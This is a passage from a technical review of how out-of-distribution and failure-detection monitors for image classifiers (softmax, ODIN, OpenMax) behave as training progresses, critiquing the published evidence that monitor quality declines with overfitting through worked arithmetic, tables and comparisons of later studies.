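The extended study's main conclusion is that monitor performance is unstable, even among classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. Henriksson and colleagues looked at clusters of high-accuracy classifiers, many of which differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Within these clusters, AUROC varied by as much as 10 points with Tiny ImageNet and 20 points with SVHN. Among classifiers with more than 95% accuracy, the false positive rate at 95% TPR ranged from 45% to 72%. The training results did not indicate which classifier would have the better monitor.

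Poorly chosen settings could explain some of this variation for ODIN and OpenMax. But the variation also occurred with the softmax monitor, which has no settings besides the threshold.

The plots combine four networks and three monitors, so these ranges do not measure how much one network changes between neighbouring checkpoints. At the best checkpoints alone, AUROC ranges from 83.5% to 97.2% with SVHN and from 83.5% to 89.1% with Tiny ImageNet. Differences between networks and between monitors could therefore account for more than half of each range. The researchers also note that the variation seems to depend partly on the network.

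Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, provide more direct evidence from a single network. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked its AUROC against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Late in training, test accuracy was stable but AUROC still varied sharply, so saving the checkpoint slightly earlier or later could make the monitor much better or worse. ODIN and other scores computed from the same network were also unstable.

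They then tested how sensitive the finished network was to small changes in its weights. They moved the weights by a distance α in a random direction d,

θ = θ_final + α · d

and measured the AUROC again, using ten random directions. Even small shifts could change the AUROC sharply. Further training also shifts the weights slightly, so this sensitivity could explain why neighbouring checkpoints differ. When the researchers averaged the weights over the later part of training, the AUROC became more stable.

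A checkpoint's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well its monitor works. A team that tests a monitor on one checkpoint but deploys a different checkpoint needs to test the monitor again, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate.

### How strong the evidence for a decline is

Henriksson and colleagues conclude from the first study that monitors get worse when the classifier starts to overfit, but the results table gives this only limited support. All six runs reached their best test accuracy at epoch 284 or later, so no classifier had clearly peaked long before training ended. The researchers say the variable-rate runs were the ones that overfitted, yet DenseNet's variable-rate run had the highest AUROC in the table, at epoch 284.

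The clearest drop is on VGG16, where the softmax AUROC fell from 0.845 in the augmented run to 0.814 in the variable-rate run. The two runs used different learning rates, so overfitting is only one possible reason. The softmax and OpenMax rows for the variable-rate run may be swapped in the published table, because OpenMax has the higher AUPRC in the other five runs but the softmax monitor has the higher one in this run. If they are swapped, the softmax monitor fell only to 0.840 and OpenMax fell from 0.853 to 0.814, so both monitors got worse in either case.

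The researchers base their conclusion mainly on two other metrics. They report that one of these, the false negative rate at 95% FPR, or miss rate, is higher for the most accurate checkpoints.

Two column headings in their table appear to be swapped, which affects the size of this rise. The following check uses only arithmetic on the published numbers and is not the researchers' own. The table below shows the softmax results as printed, and its first row gives the result from the group's earlier framework paper.

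| Classifier | Printed as precision at 95% recall | Printed as false negative rate at 95% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, framework paper | 0.623 | 0.0022 |
| VGG16, plain | 0.0045 | 0.722 |
| VGG16, augmented | 0.0015 | 0.703 |
| VGG16, variable rate | 0.0105 | 0.549 |
| DenseNet, plain | 0.0015 | 0.700 |
| DenseNet, augmented | 0.0024 | 0.704 |
| DenseNet, variable rate | 0.0049 | 0.739 |

With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, the values from the first study are impossible under their printed headings:

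- At 95% recall, the monitor rejects 9,500 of the 10,000 outliers. Even if it also rejected all 10,000 inliers, 9,500 of its 19,500 rejections would be correct, a precision of 0.487. The printed values are all about 0.01 or lower.
- A false negative rate of 0.70 at 95% FPR would mean that the TPR stays at or below 30% until the FPR reaches 95%. The AUROC could then be at most 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.34. The same table gives AUROCs above 0.80.

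Swapping the two headings removes both problems and puts the numbers in the same range as those in the framework paper by Henriksson and colleagues. The swap also matches the description in the text, because the false negative rate is then highest in each network's most accurate run.

The rise is very small. On DenseNet, the softmax monitor misses 15 of the 10,000 outliers after the plain run, 24 after the augmented run and 49 after the variable-rate run. On VGG16, it misses 45, 15 and 105. Across both monitors, the miss rate ranges from about 0.1% to 1%, at a threshold that rejects 95% of valid inputs. Hardly any system could operate at that threshold, so we can infer little from the rise about how many outliers a monitor would miss in use.

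Some of the missed images may not be errors. Each Tiny ImageNet class supplies about 50 of the 10,000 outliers, so all 49 missed on DenseNet could come from a single class that overlaps with CIFAR-10, such as a kind of cat. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that the rise could be due to overconfidence from overfitting or to the similarity of some outliers to the training images, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

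The researchers also inferred a decline in the monitor from the coverage breakpoint CBPL, which was lower for more accurate checkpoints. As explained earlier, CBPL can fall even if the monitor stays equally good, so a lower value is not evidence of a decline.

The published CBPL values also raise doubts about how the researchers calculated them. Two values in the first study (50.4% and 50.9%, for VGG16 after the plain run) exceed the 50% limit, as does the 52.9% in the extended study. In the framework paper, Henriksson and colleagues report a CBPL of 22.6% for a VGG16 with 91.9% accuracy. In the first study, a VGG16 with almost the same accuracy and a lower AUROC has about twice that CBPL (46.0%).

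Values below 50% can conflict with the other metrics too. Take the softmax monitor for DenseNet after the variable-rate run, where the accuracy is 94.56% and the CBPL is 41.8%:

1. The monitor accepts 41.8% of 20,000 inputs, or about 8,370.
2. To restore the original accuracy, 94.56% of these answers must be correct, which is about 7,914. If every answer on an outlier counts as wrong, all 7,914 are inliers, so the monitor rejects at most 21% of the inliers.
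3. At most 455 of the accepted inputs are outliers, so the monitor rejects at least 95.4% of the outliers.

The FPR at 95% TPR should therefore be at most 21%, but the precision of 0.739, read under the corrected heading, corresponds to an FPR of about 34%. The extended study has a similar conflict. For WRN-28 with the softmax monitor, it reports an FPR of 46%, although a CBPL of 41.7% and an accuracy of 95% would imply at most 21%. In the framework paper, the same calculation gives 58%, close to the 57% implied by its precision.

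The two later studies may have counted errors differently from the framework paper, but the cause is unclear from the published descriptions. This problem doesn't affect AUROC, which is calculated from the anomaly scores and whether each image is an outlier, not from the classifier's answers.

The extended study's one large failure was on noise, where VGG16's AUROC was 5.5% to 33%. Henriksson and colleagues report that VGG16 had particular trouble with noise at later, more accurate epochs, but not while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%. They attribute this to overfitting.

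Henriksson generalizes this result in his thesis, writing that outlier detection "quickly deteriorated" once a model began to overfit, until the model could not separate normal data from noise. However, this happened to only one of the four networks, VGG16. According to the extended study, all four overfitted during roughly the same epochs, and the best checkpoints of the other three had AUROCs of 83.5% to 99.8% on noise. Overfitting alone therefore can't explain the failure, though it may have contributed.

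### Other limits of the experiments

The number of points in the plots makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Checkpoints from the same run share most of their training history, so 31 of them don't count as independent tests. The first study has six independent training runs and the extended study has four. Accuracy and AUROC also both tend to rise early in training because the network is learning, so a correlation between them across checkpoints doesn't show that higher accuracy causes better monitoring.

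Neither paper reports repeated runs with the same settings, so it is hard to know which differences are due to chance. Cheng and colleagues trained each of their networks five times. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.63% ± 0.26 for the softmax monitor and 92.13% ± 0.96 for ODIN, while the accuracy was 94.98% ± 0.11. These AUROCs are averages over six sets of outliers, and the spread for a single set could be larger. A one-point difference between two ODIN results from single runs may therefore be due to chance. The three-point drop for VGG16's softmax monitor is larger, but it is still weak evidence because it comes from only one run of each kind.

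How the researchers tuned the monitors also affects the trend. In the first study, they tried 1,000 combinations of OpenMax settings at one epoch and used the best one for all the others. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this adds uncertainty, since the settings may not suit the network at other stages of training. The OpenMax results, but not the softmax results, could therefore look better or worse depending on how similar each checkpoint is to the one used for tuning.

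In the extended study, the researchers tried 168 combinations of settings for ODIN and 50 for OpenMax. For each monitor, they chose the combination with the best average AUROC over the same outlier sets they used to report results. This probably makes both monitors look better than they would with unknown outliers. They also selected the best checkpoints by accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, which they then used as the inliers. This may slightly inflate the reported accuracies.

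The overlap between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet matters most for the trend, because the trend is clearest with Tiny ImageNet outliers. If a tenth of the outliers belonged to CIFAR-10 classes and received the same scores as inliers, a monitor that perfectly separated the other outliers from the inliers would still have an AUROC of only 0.95. As the classifier gets better at recognising cats, it may also become more confident about the cats in Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC would then fall even though the classifier's answers on those images were improving. Tajwar and colleagues considered the overlap small enough to use the same two datasets, but they excluded STL-10 as a source of outliers for CIFAR-10 because those two share nine of their ten classes.

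### Later tests of the claim

Cheng and colleagues come closest to repeating the extended study's experiment. They use a different network but the same number of epochs and learning rate schedule. They describe three stages. At first, the training and test errors fall and the AUROC rises. Then the training error approaches zero and the test error continues to fall, but the AUROC also falls. Finally, the test accuracy settles while the AUROC fluctuates.

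This supports both the rise and the later decline. It also shows that the decline can begin while the classifier is still becoming more accurate on new images, so a team that watches only test accuracy would miss it. Accuracy and AUROC can't keep a linear relationship through the second stage.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) followed text classifiers through training and found less support for a rise. The researchers took networks already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further for a classification task. They tested monitors at checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss (the loss on held-out data) had still not risen at 20,000 steps.

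Longer training made outlier detection worse for every combination of monitor and network except one. The false positive rate worsened more than the AUROC. Detection may have improved before the first checkpoint, or during the networks' earlier training. The decline occurred without a rise in validation loss, the usual warning sign of overfitting.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained generative models, which learn to produce data rather than classify it, can detect outliers as well as fully trained ones, or better. These models do not monitor a classifier, so the result is only indirectly relevant to the claim.

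Two studies from 2026 compare different classifiers instead of checkpoints. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, a larger residual network, with 21 monitors and eight sets of outliers. The versions differed only in how they had been trained to classify images from ImageNet. The first study by Henriksson and colleagues also compared training runs, but on a much smaller scale.

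The experiments measured the relationship between AUROC and accuracy with Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard training method (ρ = 0.38). At higher accuracies it tended to fall, but this trend was very weak (ρ = −0.082) and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the rankings (ρ² ≈ 0.007). Over all versions, there was almost no relationship (ρ = 0.04).

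The rise may partly reflect the training method rather than accuracy in general, because most of the less accurate versions had trained on images altered by an attack program. The pattern also depended on the monitor. Up to the standard level of accuracy, the softmax monitor improved steeply, while some distance-based monitors improved only modestly. Beyond that level, some monitors got clearly worse and one did not decline at all.

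*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found a stronger positive correlation between classification performance and outlier detection in classifiers that read imagined movements from brain signals. The correlation was 0.59 for monitors that combine several networks and 0.56 for monitors that run one network repeatedly with random units switched off. But their median AUROCs were only 0.54 and 0.60, respectively, so a typical monitor was not much better than chance.

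## Why a monitor can improve as the classifier becomes more accurate

Many monitors compute their scores from the classifier's logits or internal features. As the classifier learns to tell its classes apart, it usually becomes more confident about inliers. If its confidence on outliers rises by less, the anomaly scores of the two groups move apart, and the monitor improves even though nobody has changed it. This could explain why AUROC rose with accuracy in many of the epoch-by-epoch results.

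This explanation applies only to detecting outliers. Detecting the classifier's mistakes is different because the set of mistakes changes at every checkpoint. A monitor can get worse at finding them while the classifier becomes more accurate.

### How training pulls the scores apart

Before it computes logits, a neural classifier condenses the image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). Each class k has a weight vector wₖ, and in the simplest version the logit is the product of the two:

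zₖ = wₖ · φ(x)

If the feature vector keeps its direction but doubles in length, every logit doubles. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14. If the second class is correct, the classifier is wrong and the loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14. Training therefore tends to lengthen the feature vectors of images that the classifier gets right and shorten those of images that it gets wrong.

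Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked these lengths while training a small network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using the other four as outliers. The vectors of both groups started about equally long, but those of the known classes grew much more. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network treats an image of an unknown class like a difficult training image, for which it has learned to produce a shorter vector. The measured lengths fit this explanation but don't prove it.

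They recommend using the highest logit as the normality score. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall level, which carries some of the information about length. In the same run, the highest logit separated known from unknown classes better than the top softmax probability did.

A more accurate classifier improves the monitor only if the outliers lack the features that the classifier has learned. Vaze and colleagues also trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on other species. The AUROC was 88.3% for unknown species that had little in common with the known ones, and 79.3% for those that shared more attributes with them, such as bill shape. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case of this overlap when they showed dogs to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

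### A model with two normal distributions

Suppose the anomaly scores of inliers and outliers follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Let d be the distance between their means, divided by σ. The difference between the scores of a random outlier and a random inlier is then also normal, with a mean of d·σ and a standard deviation of √2·σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

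AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Separation d | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 9% |

Each equal increase in separation, d, adds less to AUROC than the one before. From d = 2 to d = 3, AUROC rises by only 0.06, although the share of outliers the monitor rejects at the same false positive rate rises from 64% to 91%. Vaze and colleagues suggest this flattening as one possible reason their trend was less clear at very high accuracies.

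A wider gap between the means improves the monitor only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the standard deviation of the scores. If training triples the gap and doubles the standard deviation, a d of 1 rises to 1.5. If training triples both, d stays at 1 and the monitor is no better.

The model shows which way AUROC will move, but real scores are not normally distributed, so it is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. The softmax monitor that Henriksson and colleagues evaluated in 2019 had an AUROC of 0.857, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.5. For that separation, the model predicts an FPR95 of about 55%, close to the actual 57%. But it also predicts that the monitor rejects about 45% of outliers at a 5% false positive rate, and the actual figure was 28.4%.

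A monitor that doesn't use the classifier, such as the motorway autoencoder, can serve as a control. If the softmax monitor's outlier AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.86 while the control's stays the same, the improvement comes from the classifier. If the control's AUROC changes too, the test images have changed.

### Fewer misclassified inliers

Accuracy can also raise the outlier AUROC in a more mechanical way. A softmax monitor often gives high anomaly scores to inliers that the classifier gets wrong, and these are easy to confuse with outliers. A more accurate classifier simply has fewer of them. Because AUROC is an average over inliers, it splits exactly into two parts, with a for the classifier's accuracy:

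AUROC = a · AUROC(correct inliers) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified inliers)

Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts for their 56 versions of ResNet-50. The table shows the averages for three monitors. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM uses statistics of the features in many layers. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Monitor | Failure AUROC | AUROC, correct inliers | AUROC, misclassified inliers | Gain from 10 more points of accuracy |
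|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% | 2.3 points |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% | 0.0 points |

A ten-point rise in accuracy would therefore raise the softmax monitor's AUROC by 2.3 points even if the monitor became no better at handling either kind of inlier. In the first study by Henriksson and colleagues, AUROC rose by roughly ten points for the same change in accuracy. If the gap between the two kinds of inlier was similar on CIFAR-10, this effect accounts for about a quarter of that rise.

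Krumpl and colleagues found that this does not explain the whole correlation, at least for their classifiers, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that it might. The AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified inliers each rose and then fell as accuracy increased, in much the same pattern as the total AUROC.

GRAM also shows how much a monitor's performance can differ between the two targets. It detected outliers about as well as the other two monitors, but its scores contained almost no information about which inliers the classifier got wrong.

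### When the remaining mistakes are harder to find

Suppose a classifier gets 140 of 1,000 images wrong. In 100 of these mistakes, the image is blurred or cut off, so the monitor scores them higher than 95% of the correct answers, on average. The other 40 are confident mistakes, which the monitor scores higher than only 70% of the correct answers, on average. The failure AUROC is the average of these percentages over all 140 mistakes, or about 0.88.

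Further training corrects 90 of the easy mistakes, and those answers now score like the other correct ones. Accuracy rises from 86% to 95%. The 50 remaining mistakes include all 40 confident ones, so the failure AUROC falls to 0.75, even though the monitor is as good as before on every image that is still wrong.

Failure ROC curves from two epochs therefore come from different tests, because an image that counts as a positive at epoch 50 may be a negative at epoch 150. A fairer comparison of the rankings uses only the images that the classifier gets wrong at both checkpoints or right at both. In the example, this gives 0.75 at each checkpoint. But it leaves out the 90 images that the classifier learned to get right, so it can't show whether the whole system improved. AUGRC can show this because it includes accuracy.

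The control monitor is useful here as well, because any change in its failure AUROC comes from the new set of mistakes.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) concludes that comparing AUROC is fair only when the underlying classifiers are the same, and warns that the metric can encourage researchers to sacrifice accuracy. The paper argues this with an artificial classifier, and a small example shows the same effect. If a classifier's ten answers, sorted from least to most confident, are right, wrong, right, right, wrong, and then five right, its accuracy is 80% and the failure AUROC is 0.75. If the least confident answer becomes wrong but keeps its confidence score, accuracy falls to 70% and the failure AUROC rises to 0.90. If the third and fourth answers also become wrong, accuracy falls to 50% and the failure AUROC reaches a perfect 1.

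Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) reject this criticism in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. They argue that a real classifier's confidence would be unlikely to stay the same if its answer changed. They also argue that a classifier with perfect ranking is more useful because its user knows when to trust it.

Their second point fails in this example. The original classifier's five most confident answers were already correct, and it got three more answers right overall. By the earlier formula, AUGRC worsens from 0.06 to 0.125. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also recommends a single score that accounts for a method's effect on the classifier. Galil and colleagues have stronger support in their data, which show no general tendency for less accurate classifiers to have a higher failure AUROC.

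### Accuracy and the detection of unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a link between accuracy and outlier detection. They trained a small network on some classes of a dataset and tested whether it could recognise images of the remaining classes as unknown. Across three training methods and five standard benchmarks, accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

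This correlation arises partly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and unknown digits are easy to detect. Both tasks are harder on Tiny ImageNet. The correlation would therefore be high even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one benchmark.

A larger test avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues tested ready-made ImageNet classifiers of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among residual networks alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, didn't fit the trend, but it had an advantage because its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

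Vaze and colleagues then improved the training of the small network step by step, using 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet as known and the other 180 as unknown. The monitor used the highest logit throughout.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, learning rate lowered in steps | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, learning rate lowered smoothly | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger alterations of the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
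| 600 epochs, learning rate reset twice | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

The changes in training raised both the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's AUROC at every step, but not in proportion. Going from 100 to 200 epochs, together with the new learning rate schedule, added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. The gradual start and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full certainty, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 points of AUROC.

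The same experiments showed that some of the apparent advantage of newer monitors had come from comparing them with a poorly trained classifier. Other papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the softmax baseline on this benchmark. Vaze and colleagues trace that figure to networks trained for only 30 epochs. When they trained for 100 epochs, the same baseline reached 68.9%.

### The mistakes of 523 ImageNet classifiers

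Galil and colleagues measured how well the top softmax probability separated correct answers from mistakes in each of 523 published ImageNet classifiers. The failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03, so a classifier's accuracy was almost no help in predicting its failure AUROC.

Within families of similar networks, however, the correlation was often strong, and it went in both directions:

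| Family | Number of classifiers | Correlation of failure AUROC with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, best training methods | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| Vision transformers, other training methods | 26 | 0.23 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

Some of the 43 groups have only four members, and four classifiers will rank in the same order on accuracy and monitor quality by chance one time in 24, so the extreme values for small groups mean little. The reversal for XCiT, another transformer-based design, is harder to dismiss. Its more accurate versions had worse monitors with ordinary training but better ones with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs.

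For residual networks, the effect of accuracy depends greatly on what the monitor has to detect. More accurate networks were better at detecting unknown classes in the test by Vaze and colleagues, but slightly worse at ranking their own mistakes in this test. According to Krumpl and colleagues, a companion study by Galil's group found a positive correlation between accuracy and the detection of unknown classes.

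Galil and colleagues also found almost no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, which weakens a theoretical argument from Vaze and colleagues. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Minimising the cross-entropy loss with unlimited data produces a calibrated classifier, so Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated and its low confidence should be a better warning of an unknown class. However, even good calibration on known classes does not guarantee anything about unknown ones.

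Calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence will rank its right answers above its mistakes. Galil and colleagues imagine a stock market classifier that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its failure AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same confidence. A second classifier is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, yet an investor who acts only on the 0.6 answers never loses.

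A milder version of this occurs among real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raises its accuracy on accepted images above 95%. The transformer exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images.

### Large pretrained models

Results for large pretrained models are also mixed. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tested separate predictors, called assessors, that estimate whether a language model will answer an exam question correctly. The assessors' failure AUROC tended to be higher for more accurate language models. It was high only for accurate models, but not for all of them.

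The strongest assessors used OpenAI text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), so features shared with the language model are unlikely to explain this correlation. Luck may explain part of it, because a weak model guesses often and nobody can predict from the question which guesses will be right.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) separates the two targets in language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal values, detected inserted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model. At the same layers, the AUROC for predicting whether an inserted error would turn a right answer into a wrong one was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. A probe can thus detect an abnormal input almost perfectly even when the same layers don't help predict whether the model will fail on it.

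For image classifiers, the link between accuracy and outlier detection has weakened as researchers have tested more training methods. Krumpl and colleagues note that vision transformers are often more accurate than older designs but worse at outlier detection, possibly because researchers developed most monitors on the older designs. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom had worked on *Open-Set Recognition*, that found a negative correlation between accuracy and outlier detection in large tests. Krumpl and colleagues consider the study's selection of models too narrow to settle the question.

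### Whether accuracy is the cause

Architecture, pretraining, altered training images and the learning rate can each affect both the classifier and its monitor. If a better learning rate produces cleaner features, accuracy and AUROC both rise, but neither increase causes the other. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative than correlations across unrelated models.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that differed in only one respect. Distillation almost always improved the failure AUROC, even when the imitated network's own failure AUROC was poor. Pretraining on a larger image collection tended to lower the failure AUROC, though eight pairs of vision transformers showed a gain of 0.16 points.

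Temperature scaling is the clearest case of a monitor improving without any gain in accuracy. It divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out images, which can't change any answer but usually improved the failure AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 and found that some training methods that raise accuracy make many monitors worse. Two of these methods, MixUp and CutMix, train the network on blends of two images. They narrow the range of the highest logits, so inliers and outliers overlap more. Monitors that depend on logits worsened most, while those based on distances or feature statistics were more stable. The particular combination of monitor and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

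Even a reliable correlation across finished classifiers wouldn't show what happens as a single classifier trains. The invented numbers below describe three training runs, each measured at two epochs.

| Run | Accuracy, epoch 150 | AUROC, epoch 150 | Accuracy, epoch 200 | AUROC, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0.82 | 86% | 0.81 |
| B | 90% | 0.86 | 91% | 0.85 |
| C | 94% | 0.89 | 95% | 0.88 |

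Across the three runs, the more accurate classifier always has the better monitor. But within each run, the monitor gets worse as accuracy rises, as Cheng and colleagues observed in the second stage of their training runs. An engineer choosing between training methods can therefore expect a better monitor from run C, but should stop that run at epoch 150 to get its best monitor.

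## Why a monitor can get worse when the classifier overfits

A monitor improves as long as training moves the anomaly scores of inliers and outliers apart. Later in training, the two groups can move back together, because the classifier also becomes more confident about outliers and about its own mistakes. Researchers often attribute this to overfitting, but the word covers three patterns:

| Pattern | Accuracy on test images | Loss on test images |
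|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets worse | falls | usually rises |
| The classifier becomes overconfident | stays flat | rises |
| Only the monitor gets worse | still rises | may still fall |

When accuracy falls, the classifier misclassifies more inliers, and a softmax monitor easily confuses these with outliers.

Overconfidence alone need not harm the monitor. For example, a two-class classifier might get 95% of test images right, with a confidence of 0.95 in every correct answer and 0.80 in every wrong one. Its average loss is 0.13. If more training raises these confidences to 0.99 and 0.98, the loss rises to 0.21, but the failure AUROC is still 1 because every wrong answer still has lower confidence than every correct one.

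The last pattern is the hardest to notice because it doesn't appear in the classifier's own results. Cheng and colleagues saw the outlier AUROC fall while the test error was still improving.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

The cross-entropy loss for an image reaches zero only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, and no finite logits achieve that. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the classifier gets every training image right. If all logits of an image are multiplied by a number s, the loss changes at the rate

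d(loss)/ds = Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y

where y is the correct class and pₖ are the probabilities at that value of s. The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by probability. If z_y is the highest logit, the average lies below it and the rate is negative, so larger logits always mean a lower loss. For the image with logits 8, 7 and 0 for dog, cat and truck, the losses are:

| Logits | Loss if the image shows a dog | Loss if it shows a cat |
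|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 0 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 16, 14, 0 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 32, 28, 0 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Late in training, the classifier labels nearly all training images correctly, and larger logits reduce the loss on those images. It still misclassifies some test images, and their loss grows almost in proportion to the logits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the growth of the logits, but increasing them can still reduce the training images' loss.

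Guo and colleagues made the problem well known in 2017. They observed that larger networks tend to be less well calibrated even as their accuracy improves, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recount in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*.

### Bad calibration is not the same as bad ranking

As the stock market example showed, a badly calibrated classifier can still rank its right answers above its mistakes.

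With two classes, the top probability depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

top probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number scales every gap equally, so the order of the confidences and the entire ROC curve stay the same. The table shows three invented inputs, two that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. In the last column, the gaps have grown unevenly, to 12, 9 and 10.

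| Input | Gap | Confidence | Confidence, all gaps tripled | Confidence, uneven growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 4 | 0.982 | 0.999994 | 0.999994 |
| Correct answer B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.99988 | 0.99988 |
| Mistake C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.9975 | 0.99995 |
| Failure AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Tripling the gaps makes the calibration much worse, because the classifier now assigns a probability near 1 to all three answers, including the wrong one. The ranking gets worse only when the mistake's gap grows by a larger factor than those of the correct answers. But even if all the gaps grow by the same factor, a system that keeps its old threshold can start accepting mistakes. At a threshold of 0.1, the monitor rejects mistake C when its anomaly score is 0.119 but accepts it once the score has dropped to 0.0025.

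With more than two classes, even uniform growth can change the order. The two images used earlier to explain ODIN show this:

| Size of the logits | Dog image (8, 7, 0) | Unfamiliar image (3, 1.3, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| As given | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Double | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Larger logits make the softmax probability depend more on the gap between the top two logits, and this gap is wider for the unfamiliar image. ODIN's high temperature makes the probability depend less on that gap.

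Rounding can also prevent a monitor from ranking some inputs. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17, so inputs with gaps of 20 and 40 both get an anomaly score of zero. Comparing the logit gaps directly avoids these ties.

In the networks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the bad ranking must have come mainly from differences between inputs, not from uniform growth of the logits. If uniform growth were the main cause, dividing the logits by a suitable temperature would repair the ranking. Across several networks and datasets, a temperature chosen on held-out images made failure detection slightly worse, and even one chosen on the test images barely improved it. The effect of temperature scaling varies, however, and Galil and colleagues usually saw a gain from it on ImageNet.

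Calibration can improve while confidence gets worse at ranking correct answers above mistakes. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110, a deep residual network, on CIFAR-10 with and without MixUp. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. MixUp lowered this error from 4.14% to 2.97%, but it also lowered the failure AUROC from 90.8% to 86.9%. The network had become less confident in its correct answers, and their confidence scores overlapped more with those of the mistakes.

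### Earlier checkpoints judge easy images better

In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) tracked the softmax monitor during training. They trained a version of VGG16 for 250 epochs on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They measured excess AURC separately for the 5,000 images with the highest confidence and the 5,000 with the lowest, out of 10,000.

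For the images the classifier was least confident about, the ranking kept improving until the end of training. For those it was most confident about, the ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then got steadily worse, so the final checkpoint was one of the worst. Geifman and colleagues say the same pattern appeared on their other datasets but don't show those results.

They attribute this to the network learning easy images first and later changing its weights mainly to fit the hard ones. This happens because the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. The slope's magnitude is 0.01 for a training image with p = 0.99 and 0.8 for one with p = 0.2. Hard images therefore cause most of the weight changes late in training, and those changes also shift the logits of easy images.

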